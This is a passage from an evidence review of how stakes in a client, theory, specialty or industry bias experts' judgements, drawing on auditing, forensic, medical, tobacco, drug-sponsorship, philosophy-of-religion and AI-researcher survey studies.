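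The experts used two standard instruments, a psychopathy checklist that calls for judgements about an offender's character and another that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores on both, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the average gap on the psychopathy checklist was about three points in each of the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. The gap was smaller on the other instrument. Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* likewise describes more bias where the scoring was more subjective.

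Medical Xpress' *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013) notes that not every expert favoured the supposed client. The researchers later sent the participants their scores to let them compare themselves with the others. According to the researchers' account in Pacific Standard, the experts still did not see the bias in themselves.

### Loyalty without a financial reward

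The auditors and forensic experts had a client, but no one offered them more money for a favourable answer. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of money in a second experiment with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated the sale of an imaginary company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

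The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The clients would never see these valuations, and the agents were paid only for accuracy. The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which together make up about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

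Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client. These incentives made no statistically significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients. In a third experiment, every agent received $9, but some knew their clients better than others. The two sides' valuations still differed by about $5 million, and neither anonymity nor a friendly conversation beforehand changed that gap significantly.

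Money may still matter. With 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the sums were trivial. But the experiment shows that a person can lean towards a side without gaining anything by it. Rules that cover only shareholdings would miss such a person, for example a retired nuclear engineer who has no shares but still thinks of the industry as "us".

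### How much these biases would cost a listener

These measurements can replace some of the invented figures in the theory. In the earlier example, a disinterested expert is right 80% of the time and a listener starts at 0.5. In a simple model, the expert forms an impression with a bell-shaped error and says "continue" when the impression passes a fixed threshold. A stake pushes the impression upwards. The experiments compare two opposed sides, so half the gap between them is a reasonable guess at how far each side moved.

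| Size of bias taken from | Gap between sides, in standard deviations | Chance of "continue" if beneficial | Chance of "continue" if not | Listener's probability after "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Auditors (Moore and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Forensic experts, largest gap (Murrie and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Buyers' and sellers' agents (Moore and colleagues) | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

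If real stakes distorted judgement no more than the stakes in these experiments did, an insider's judgement would keep most, though not all, of its weight as evidence. The hypothetical insider used to illustrate the theory, whose "continue" raised the listener's probability only to 0.58, was much more biased than anyone in these experiments. However, the calculation covers only one speaker, and further experts with the same client would share the same bias. It also assumes that speakers report what they believe, and some insiders will knowingly claim more than they believe.

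### Stakes in a theory

Scientists can have a stake in a theory as well as in a client. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which strongly promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists were then defending the use of rewards in classrooms against critics who thought rewards undermined children's interest in a task. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

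Mahoney randomly divided the reviewers into five groups and received 67 reviews. Every group read the same introduction and the same description of the method. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. A second saw the same graph with two labels exchanged, so that the results contradicted that view. On a scale from 0 to 6, the reviewers rated the method at 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Their average recommendations on publication were 3.2 and 1.8, meaning that they usually advised accepting the first version with moderate revisions and rejecting the second or demanding major revisions.

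The most telling result came from an unintended typing error. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results (25%) mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones (71%). The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. Among reviewers who saw no results, 36% mentioned it, but they had one fewer clue because the other versions included a table with data for twelve children, which contradicted the eight in the method. The comparison still suggests that unwelcome results increased reviewers' scrutiny more than welcome results reduced it.

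Reviewers may simply prefer studies with positive results. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers recommended the positive version more often, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. Elson and colleagues ran a similar test on 127 reviewers of conference abstracts, and Discover Magazine reported that the version with a statistically significant result got the better overall recommendation. None of these reviewers had an evident stake in the findings.

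A preference for clear effects cannot easily explain Mahoney's result, because the version his reviewers were expected to dislike also reported a clear effect, in the opposite direction. The reviewers might still have preferred treatments that help to treatments that harm. Mahoney could have checked this by sending the same manuscripts to critics of behaviourism, but he tested only reviewers he assumed were sympathetic to it because of the journal they reviewed for.

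In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler had sceptics and parapsychologists, who study claimed abilities such as telepathy, rate the quality of research reports whose results either supported or contradicted their own position. Each camp gave better ratings to reports that agreed with it. Of all the experiments, this comes closest to the question of whether insiders' own technology should continue, because parapsychology would have little reason to exist if there were nothing for it to study. The sceptics' bias matters as much as the parapsychologists', since an outsider might otherwise have treated the sceptics as neutral judges.

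Koehler could vary the results that people read, but he could not assign people to a group. His survey therefore shows that both groups judged evidence by its conclusion, but not that a career in parapsychology caused this, because people who already believed in telepathy were more likely to choose that career. In a separate laboratory experiment, he used background information to induce a belief in science graduate students. They too rated reports more highly when the reports agreed with their belief, and the effect was larger when the belief was stronger. Belief alone can therefore produce the bias, even when people have no salary or reputation to protect.

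This bias can be reasonable. Anyone who is nearly certain that telepathy does not exist should suspect a flaw in a study that finds it. Koehler raised this defence himself, and it is partly convincing for a single study. Over many studies the habit does damage, because errors go unnoticed in work whose results researchers welcome. But a biased reader's objection can still be valid. Mahoney's reviewers who disliked the results, for example, were right about the eight children.

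Koehler also found less bias in narrow judgements, such as whether the randomisation was adequate, than in broad ones, such as the overall quality of the method. Similarly, the gap in Murrie's study was smaller on the more factual of the two instruments. These results suggest asking insiders specific questions and being more cautious about their general verdicts, including on whether their technology should continue.

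### Warnings, second thoughts and disclosure

Babcock and Loewenstein used the motorcycle case to test the simplest remedy, telling people about the bias. They gave students a paragraph about self-serving judgement and a short test to check that they had understood it. Landeo reports that this changed neither the students' expectations nor how often they settled. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having them write an essay in favour of the other side did not help either.

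Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, randomly assigned this exercise to some of 49 pairs of business students before they negotiated. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $4,676 in pairs that did the exercise and $21,783 in pairs that didn't. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 4% with the exercise and 35% without it.

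Later studies were less encouraging. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) randomly assigned 468 law students to one side of an injury case and gave half of them the same exercise. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would do, but their views of a fair settlement stayed biased. Stark and Milyavsky also describe other researchers' failed attempt to reproduce the original benefit with practising lawyers working on their own cases. Those researchers suspected that people resist such exercises more when they have more invested in the outcome. A nuclear engineer who lists a reactor's weak points might likewise correct her estimate of an accident's probability, yet remain just as sure that the risk is fair to the people living nearby.

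Disclosure warns listeners to allow for a bias that the speaker cannot remove. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accuracy. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggested a figure. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed too high. They disclosed the second arrangement to only some of the estimators.

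| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| From a high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| From a high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggested figures when the conflict was disclosed, and although estimators who knew about it took more off than those who did not, the extra discount was smaller than the increase, so the final guesses were higher. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, as in the theory of cheap talk, or may feel that a warned listener has no right to complain. According to a summary by James R. Martin, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already argued that disclosure could increase auditors' bias.

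The advisers in the previous experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore help by discouraging new conflicts. It helps less when an insider's whole career is the conflict, because the insider cannot decline that as a doctor can decline a drug company's fee.

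### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system for two years.

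In the other group, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their reports matched these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because violations had become harder to hide.

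Because the changes were introduced together, the Gujarat trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also dealt mainly with false reports, whereas the E-Settle agents in the laboratory seem to have believed their valuations. An auditor who writes down a reading just under the limit, whatever the instrument shows, is probably lying. Paying the E-Settle agents for accuracy did not rid them of bias, though the bonus was only $3. Larger rewards and regular checks may well improve sincere judgements too, but the Gujarat trial is better evidence that they deter false reports.

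The checks worked because a second engineer could return to the same chimney and measure it again. Nobody could have checked an estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe that way in 1976. The Gujarat method suits the measurable parts of judging whether a technology should continue, such as its emissions, costs and number of minor accidents. For the other parts, a regulator could still choose and pay the experts, but would have no second measurement to check their estimates against.

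### From half an hour to a career

The stakes in the laboratory were a few dollars, a course grade or a client the participant had just met, and they usually lasted less than a day. The judgements concerned one lawsuit, one company, one offender or one manuscript. An insider's stake may be a livelihood, a circle of friends and thirty years of work, and the judgement may affect a whole industry. No experiment has traced how bias grows with the stake, so it is unknown whether an insider's bias would be many times larger. The one direct comparison of different pay schemes found no significant effect.

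In real careers, insiders have rivals who look for their mistakes and reputations that suffer when they are wrong, which could reduce bias. But experience teaches people about their own bias only if they recognise its effects. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff doubted that lawyers learn this way, because a lawyer who loses a case can blame an unfair judge. An engineer can similarly blame an accident on the operators.

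Nobody has randomly assigned people to careers and then asked them whether those careers should exist. The parapsychologists in Koehler's study had careers that depended on the answer, but they had chosen those careers themselves.

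## Published research and medical advice from people with a stake

Nobody can run an experiment on careers, but medicine offers a rough substitute. For some diseases, two specialties provide rival treatments, and doctors from both advise similar patients. Researchers can compare the advice and, if someone later runs a trial, find out which specialty's advice was better.

### Surgeons and radiotherapists on prostate cancer

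When prostate cancer has not spread, a urologist can remove the gland or a radiation oncologist can irradiate it. The patient can also delay treatment and have regular tests, because many of these tumours grow so slowly that the men who have them will probably die of something else.

For *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000), Fowler, Barry and colleagues surveyed random samples of US urologists and radiation oncologists in 1998. Replies came from 504 urologists (64% of those asked) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%). For a man with a prostate tumour of intermediate grade and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy equally good. For most kinds of tumour, each specialty recommended its own treatment more often than the other specialty did.

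Both groups judged the same hypothetical men, so differences between patients do not explain their disagreement. They also reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about how well each treatment controlled the cancer. According to AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the US government agency that sponsored the survey, randomised trials had not yet shown whether either treatment helped patients. More than nine in ten urologists therefore agreed without trial evidence to settle the question.

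Urologists and radiation oncologists also disagree when they see the same real patients. Among 108 men who consulted both, the two specialists' recommendations matched for only 33. Urologists recommended surgery 79% of the time, and radiation oncologists recommended radiation 68% of the time. Medical Xpress (2010) describes a study of older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The pattern of specialist visits and treatments suggested that doctors' preferences affected which treatments patients received, but some of those men may have already wanted an operation when they chose to see a surgeon.

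### Whose confidence was warranted

In 1999 British researchers began a trial called ProtecT that could test these opinions. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report that 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can indicate cancer. Doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. The first two rows of the table give the results after a median of 15 years. The other rows come from the men's own reports, which Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues analysed separately in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*.

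| Outcome | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Needed pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Leaked faeces, by year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The differences in deaths are well within what chance would produce. The urologists' near-unanimous preference for surgery therefore looks overconfident, and the radiation oncologists' belief that the two treatments were equivalent has held up better. However, the trial does not prove that they are equivalent. By a rough calculation from the deaths in the table, surgery might lead to between 26 fewer and 11 more deaths per 1,000 men than radiotherapy. Many men also had a different treatment from the one they were assigned, which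 would obscure any real difference.

The trial gave stronger evidence against an opinion that the specialties shared. Neither group in the 1998 survey favoured watchful waiting, except for some men with less than ten years to live and a very mild cancer. Yet in ProtecT, the men assigned to monitoring were not significantly more likely to die of prostate cancer than those assigned to surgery or radiotherapy, and after 15 years a quarter of the monitored men were alive and had never been treated for it.

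This does not show that treatment is useless, because the cancer spread in about twice as many men on monitoring, and 61% of that group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. ProtecT's monitoring also included regular PSA tests, which made it more active than watchful waiting. An earlier Scandinavian trial found that treatment helped more than watchful waiting, but its patients already had symptoms, and in half of them the disease had reached beyond the prostate. The specialists of 1998 were probably right about men like these but too quick to treat men whose cancer had shown up only on a blood test.

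Michael Barry, who led the survey, suggested at the time that patients see one specialist of each kind to get a balanced view. A man who did so would have learned that doctors disagreed about whether surgery was better than radiotherapy, but both would probably have told him he needed treatment. *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* still recommends consulting both specialties, but only once treatment is preferable to surveillance.

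Insiders also produced the evidence against this shared opinion. Freddie Hamdy, of Oxford's department of surgical sciences, said the researchers saw the difference in cancer spread after ten years and expected it to affect survival by 15 years, but it did not. Their expectation could not easily influence the result, because patients were randomly assigned to treatments and an independent committee decided which deaths were due to prostate cancer. About 60% of American men with low-risk cancer now choose monitoring, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

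### Radiologists and breast screening

There is much less evidence about specialists who write guidelines. For *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies of conflicts of interest and found only one that examined authors' specialties. It covered 12 guidelines on whether women in their forties at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms, the X-rays that radiologists read to look for the disease.

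All five guidelines with a radiologist among their authors recommended routine screening, compared with three of the other seven. Nejstgaard and colleagues put the risk ratio at 2.10, meaning that panels with a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend screening. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.92 to 4.77. That range includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no difference. If five of the 12 guidelines were picked at random, there would be about a 7% chance that all five recommended screening.

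Among guideline authors, primary care doctors made up 38% where the guideline recommended routine screening and 90% where it did not. This difference does not show which panels misjudged the evidence. An organisation that already favours screening may also be more likely to invite radiologists onto its panel.

Specialists can absorb an opinion from their profession without gaining anything by it. In *Screening mammography beliefs and recommendations*, a web survey of primary care doctors, obstetrician-gynaecologists believed more strongly in mammography than family physicians and internists did, and were more likely to recommend it to women in their forties. This may be because their professional society's guidelines recommended it. If so, the agreement of a thousand of these doctors would add little independent evidence to the judgement of the committee that wrote the guidelines. But most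 of the generalists also recommended screening at that age, including 84% of the family physicians.

### Research that a company pays for

The largest gap between the conclusions of people with and without a stake comes from tobacco research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They found that 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

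The reviewers could all draw on the same published research, so differences in the subject matter cannot plausibly explain such a gap. Money may not have changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Either way, when nearly every industry-linked review reaches the same conclusion, another one is very weak evidence.

Drug research shows a smaller but much better-documented difference. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence about health care, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. The review draws on 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies of these products.

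| Comparison of sponsored with other studies | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

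The associations with effectiveness results and with conclusions are clear. Only four papers looked at harms, too few to show whether there was a difference. That is unfortunate because a decision to stop a technology often depends on its harms.

Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the pattern. But those checks miss a good deal. A company can ask a question that favors its product or test the product against a weak rival. Medical Xpress (2017) lists the framing of questions among the ways a sponsor can influence a study, along with selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

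### Biased studies or better drugs

Company-sponsored studies may also come out well because companies choose which drugs to test. A firm that has spent years developing a drug can drop it before an expensive trial if it looks unpromising. The firm's trials would then succeed more often even if everyone who worked on them were impartial.

A calculation with partly invented figures shows how much depends on this. Suppose half of the treatments in independent studies work, and each study gives the right answer 80% of the time. Half of the independent studies will then be favourable. At the Cochrane ratio of 1.27, about 63.5% of sponsored studies will be. Two very different assumptions produce that figure:

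- **Bias only.** Half of the sponsored treatments work, but bias makes studies favourable 91% of the time when the treatment works and 36% of the time when it does not. A favourable sponsored study should leave a reader with a probability of about 0.72 that the treatment works.
- **Selection only.** The studies are as accurate as independent ones, but 72.5% of the sponsored treatments work. A favourable study should leave the reader at about 0.91.

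A favourable independent study would leave the reader at 0.80. The same ratio can therefore be a reason to trust sponsored studies less or their products more, and it does not show which is right.

If sponsors get better results because they pick promising drugs, their conclusions should still match those results. In one of the Cochrane comparisons, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, which points to bias in how people interpreted or presented their findings. The evidence is modest because it rests on six papers and the confidence interval only just excludes 1, the value for no difference.

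Comparing trials that test the same two drugs against each other but have different sponsors would be more informative. If each manufacturer's trials found its own drug superior, they could not all be right, and skill at choosing promising drugs could not explain the contradiction. A large independent trial can also test conflicting claims, as ProtecT did for the urologists, but a society deciding whether to continue with a technology may not have 15 years to wait for the results.

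Specialists may know things that outsiders do not. A urologist who has followed hundreds of men after surgery has seen results that a radiation oncologist has not. That experience could justify confidence, but the urologist does not see how the same men would have fared without surgery. Many of them would have done well anyway, and a surgeon could easily credit the operation for their good results.

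### Advisers with company ties

Advice depends more on judgement than a trial's results do, so a stake might influence it more. Nejstgaard and colleagues combined studies of four kinds of document, comparing documents whose authors or committee members had financial conflicts of interest with documents free of such conflicts. A ratio above 1 means documents with conflicts favoured the drug or device more often.

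| Type of advice | Number | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

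The interval for each type of document includes 1, so no single type establishes an association. All four ratios are in the same direction, and the combined interval excludes 1, though the researchers decided to combine the documents only after planning the study. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* notes the interval for guidelines and says it is uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations. That seems right for guidelines but too cautious for advice as a whole.

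Opinion pieces have the highest ratio, as one would expect if stakes matter most where authors have the most freedom. But the interval runs from 0.91 to 7.55, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 underlying studies had not dealt adequately with confounding: the documents they compared differed in ways other than their authors' interests. Some studies, for example, compared articles about different cancer drugs. If advisers with company ties mostly wrote about better drugs, they would have good reason to give more favourable advice.

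Individual votes are more informative because members of one committee hear the same evidence about the same drug, so comparing votes within each meeting would largely remove differences between drugs. The pooled ratio of 1.14 is less conclusive if members with conflicts tended to attend meetings about more promising products. The ratio is also small. If 60% of members without conflicts voted for approval, about 68% of those with conflicts would.

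Hidden conflicts could make the real difference larger than it appears. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines, only one of which included a statement of interests. The researchers searched other records and found that 135 of the 254 authors (53%) had conflicts. A study that relies on such documents will count many people with a stake as having none, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

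### Whether attachment to a specialty is a conflict of interest

Most of this research concerns money, but the urologists in the 1998 survey had other attachments too. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, divide such interests into four overlapping types:

- professional interests, such as a surgeon's attachment to surgery
- intellectual interests, such as belief in one's own theory
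- ideological interests, including religious and political convictions
- personal interests, such as friendship, rivalry or the wish for fame

Some scholars, notably Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero, who helped to document the effects of tobacco and drug-company money, deny that nonfinancial interests should count as conflicts of interest. They argue that nobody can set aside a way of thinking acquired over a whole career, so the label would apply to every researcher. Rules based on it could exclude people unfairly, make panels less diverse, and force people to reveal their religion or medical history.

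The counterargument is that attachment can distort judgement as much as money. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects. He later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too, and falsified data to support this. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues treat his case as an extreme example of devotion to a theory. It also shows that someone who correctly warned about one product can be badly wrong about another.

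Researchers have found little good evidence about how often such interests matter in ordinary work. The studies are few, mostly observational and rarely replicated. Reporting is also patchy. Of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones. Non-financial interests may be rarer, or people may seldom think to declare them.

Financial and professional interests are hard to separate in practice. The EXCEL trial compared stents, which cardiologists insert to hold an artery open, with bypass operations, which surgeons perform. After five years there was no difference in the main outcome, a combination of deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the patients with stents had died. According to Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues, the manuscript played down those deaths, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned while it was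 under submission. The cardiologists had a professional interest in stents, and a stent manufacturer sponsored the trial and had financial ties to some of the authors. The surgeon who objected belonged to the specialty that would benefit if doctors preferred bypass operations, but the trial had still recorded more deaths among patients with stents.

Bero and Grundy's position is persuasive as an objection to excluding people, but less so as a guide to how much weight those people's advice deserves. A patient in 1998 needed to know that urologists tended to recommend surgery, whether because of income, training or belief in the operation. Whether that tendency counts as a conflict of interest matters for rules, but a listener who knows about it can allow for it either way.

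Researchers who dispute calling intellectual interests "conflicts of interest" still take precautions against them. Bero had co-written one of the studies in the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, and took no part in selecting the review's studies, extracting their data or assessing their quality.

### What is known about AI research

AI research has no evidence comparable to the medical evidence. Bosten and Kleinberg counted company affiliations in language-processing papers but did not test whether papers with and without them reached different conclusions. They found that 35% of papers at EMNLP, a leading conference, had an author from a company, compared with 18% at workshops, which are smaller and more specialised. The overall share has stayed above a quarter since 2018.

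Fewer than 3% of all papers had only company authors, and about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from elsewhere. This makes it difficult to sort papers into "industry" and "independent". Papers without company authors may not be very independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis in which a large majority of the academic computer scientists studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. If both groups have a stake, a comparison between them could show no difference even if the stake influenced everyone.

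Casper and colleagues also examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 authors, which argued that policies involving a heavy commitment should rest on strong evidence of risk. Five of the authors had company affiliations that the article did not mention. They included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies.

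The omission matters because companies that face regulation can benefit from delay, and readers could not take this into account. It does not refute the article, and Casper and colleagues did not identify a company affiliation for the other 12 authors, who made the same argument. Casper and colleagues also have a position, since they propose 15 goals for regulating AI. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's use of similar calls to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but people can also demand strong evidence for honest reasons.

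Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better test, which is to compare each researcher's papers from before and after they join a company. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people who join companies and those who stay in universities. But if a researcher became more enthusiastic about a technology and then took a job developing it, the test could make the job look like the cause.

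## Surveys comparing insiders with neighbouring experts and the public

Philosophers seldom gain or lose much money by their opinion on whether God exists, so philosophy of religion is useful for seeing how far specialists can differ from neighbouring experts when money matters little. In a survey of 931 philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 72.3% of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the others. Only 47 of the respondents were specialists, so chance could have moved their figure by a dozen percentage points either way. But *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists two surveys with more specialists, and both found wide gaps, of 73.1% against 23.9% and 60.5% against 15%.

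Philosophers of religion may know better arguments for God than other philosophers do. Believers may also be keener to study the subject, or the specialists may want to defend a faith they already hold. Self-selection could explain the whole gap in the 2014 survey only if theists were about fifteen times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion.

### Whether belief came before the specialism

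De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason, and 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Only ten, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their religion. Some also had a financial tie to religion, since 30% worked at faith-based institutions, though some of these were religious mainly in name.

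The sample contained 85 theists, 11 of whom had once been atheists or agnostics, and 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 of whom had once been believers. If everyone who had switched returned to their earlier view, there would be 86 theists instead of 85. Most of the theists seem to have believed before they joined the field, and their majority looks like a result of who joined. This evidence depends on people's memories and on volunteers from a mailing list and blogs. It also misses anyone who lost their faith and moved to another branch of philosophy.

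The specialists can reply that they know the arguments best, and that philosophers who dismiss theism may never have read the strongest case for it. That is a good reason to read the specialists' arguments, but it gives little support for deferring to their majority. If knowing the arguments well favoured theism, more specialists should have gained belief than lost it, but the numbers were about even. One of De Cruz's respondents began as an atheist and came to believe after studying many arguments on both sides, and another lost his faith while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*. De Cruz also cites studies in which theists and atheists each rated the arguments for their own side more highly.

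De Cruz doubts that self-selection alone should make a believer less confident, though she warns that it can give specialists a false sense of consensus. She considers prejudice a smaller problem than critics of the field suppose, because only 18% of respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. Her conclusion seems too generous, because another 16.5% said their beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and people who had only looked for support for their existing beliefs might say the same.

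She worries more about the options that the specialists overlook. Most of the specialists come from a Christian or post-Christian background, and they write mainly about Christianity, a generic theism and the scientific rejection of both. Nuclear engineers who know little about wind power have a similar blind spot.

### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Older surveys of risk experts compared people with similar training but different employers, so differences in knowledge are less likely to explain their differences of opinion. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public in 1992. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. The profession as a whole was also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, which left much to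 individual judgement.

A year later, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

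Knowledge could explain the difference between fields, because a biologist knows more about what radiation does to the body and an engineer knows more about how to contain it. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference between employers. But a toxicologist who distrusts chemicals may refuse to work for a chemical company, so self-selection could still produce the whole pattern. Both surveys are more than thirty years old.

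### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses. Among these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

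From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After that, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction.

The agreement over harms is some evidence against a self-interested motive, since people protecting their field might be expected to deny its harms. But ticking a harm on a list does not show how much it worries someone. When asked in an open question what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the researchers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all failings of the people who use AI. However, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects.

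Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five types of attitude. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
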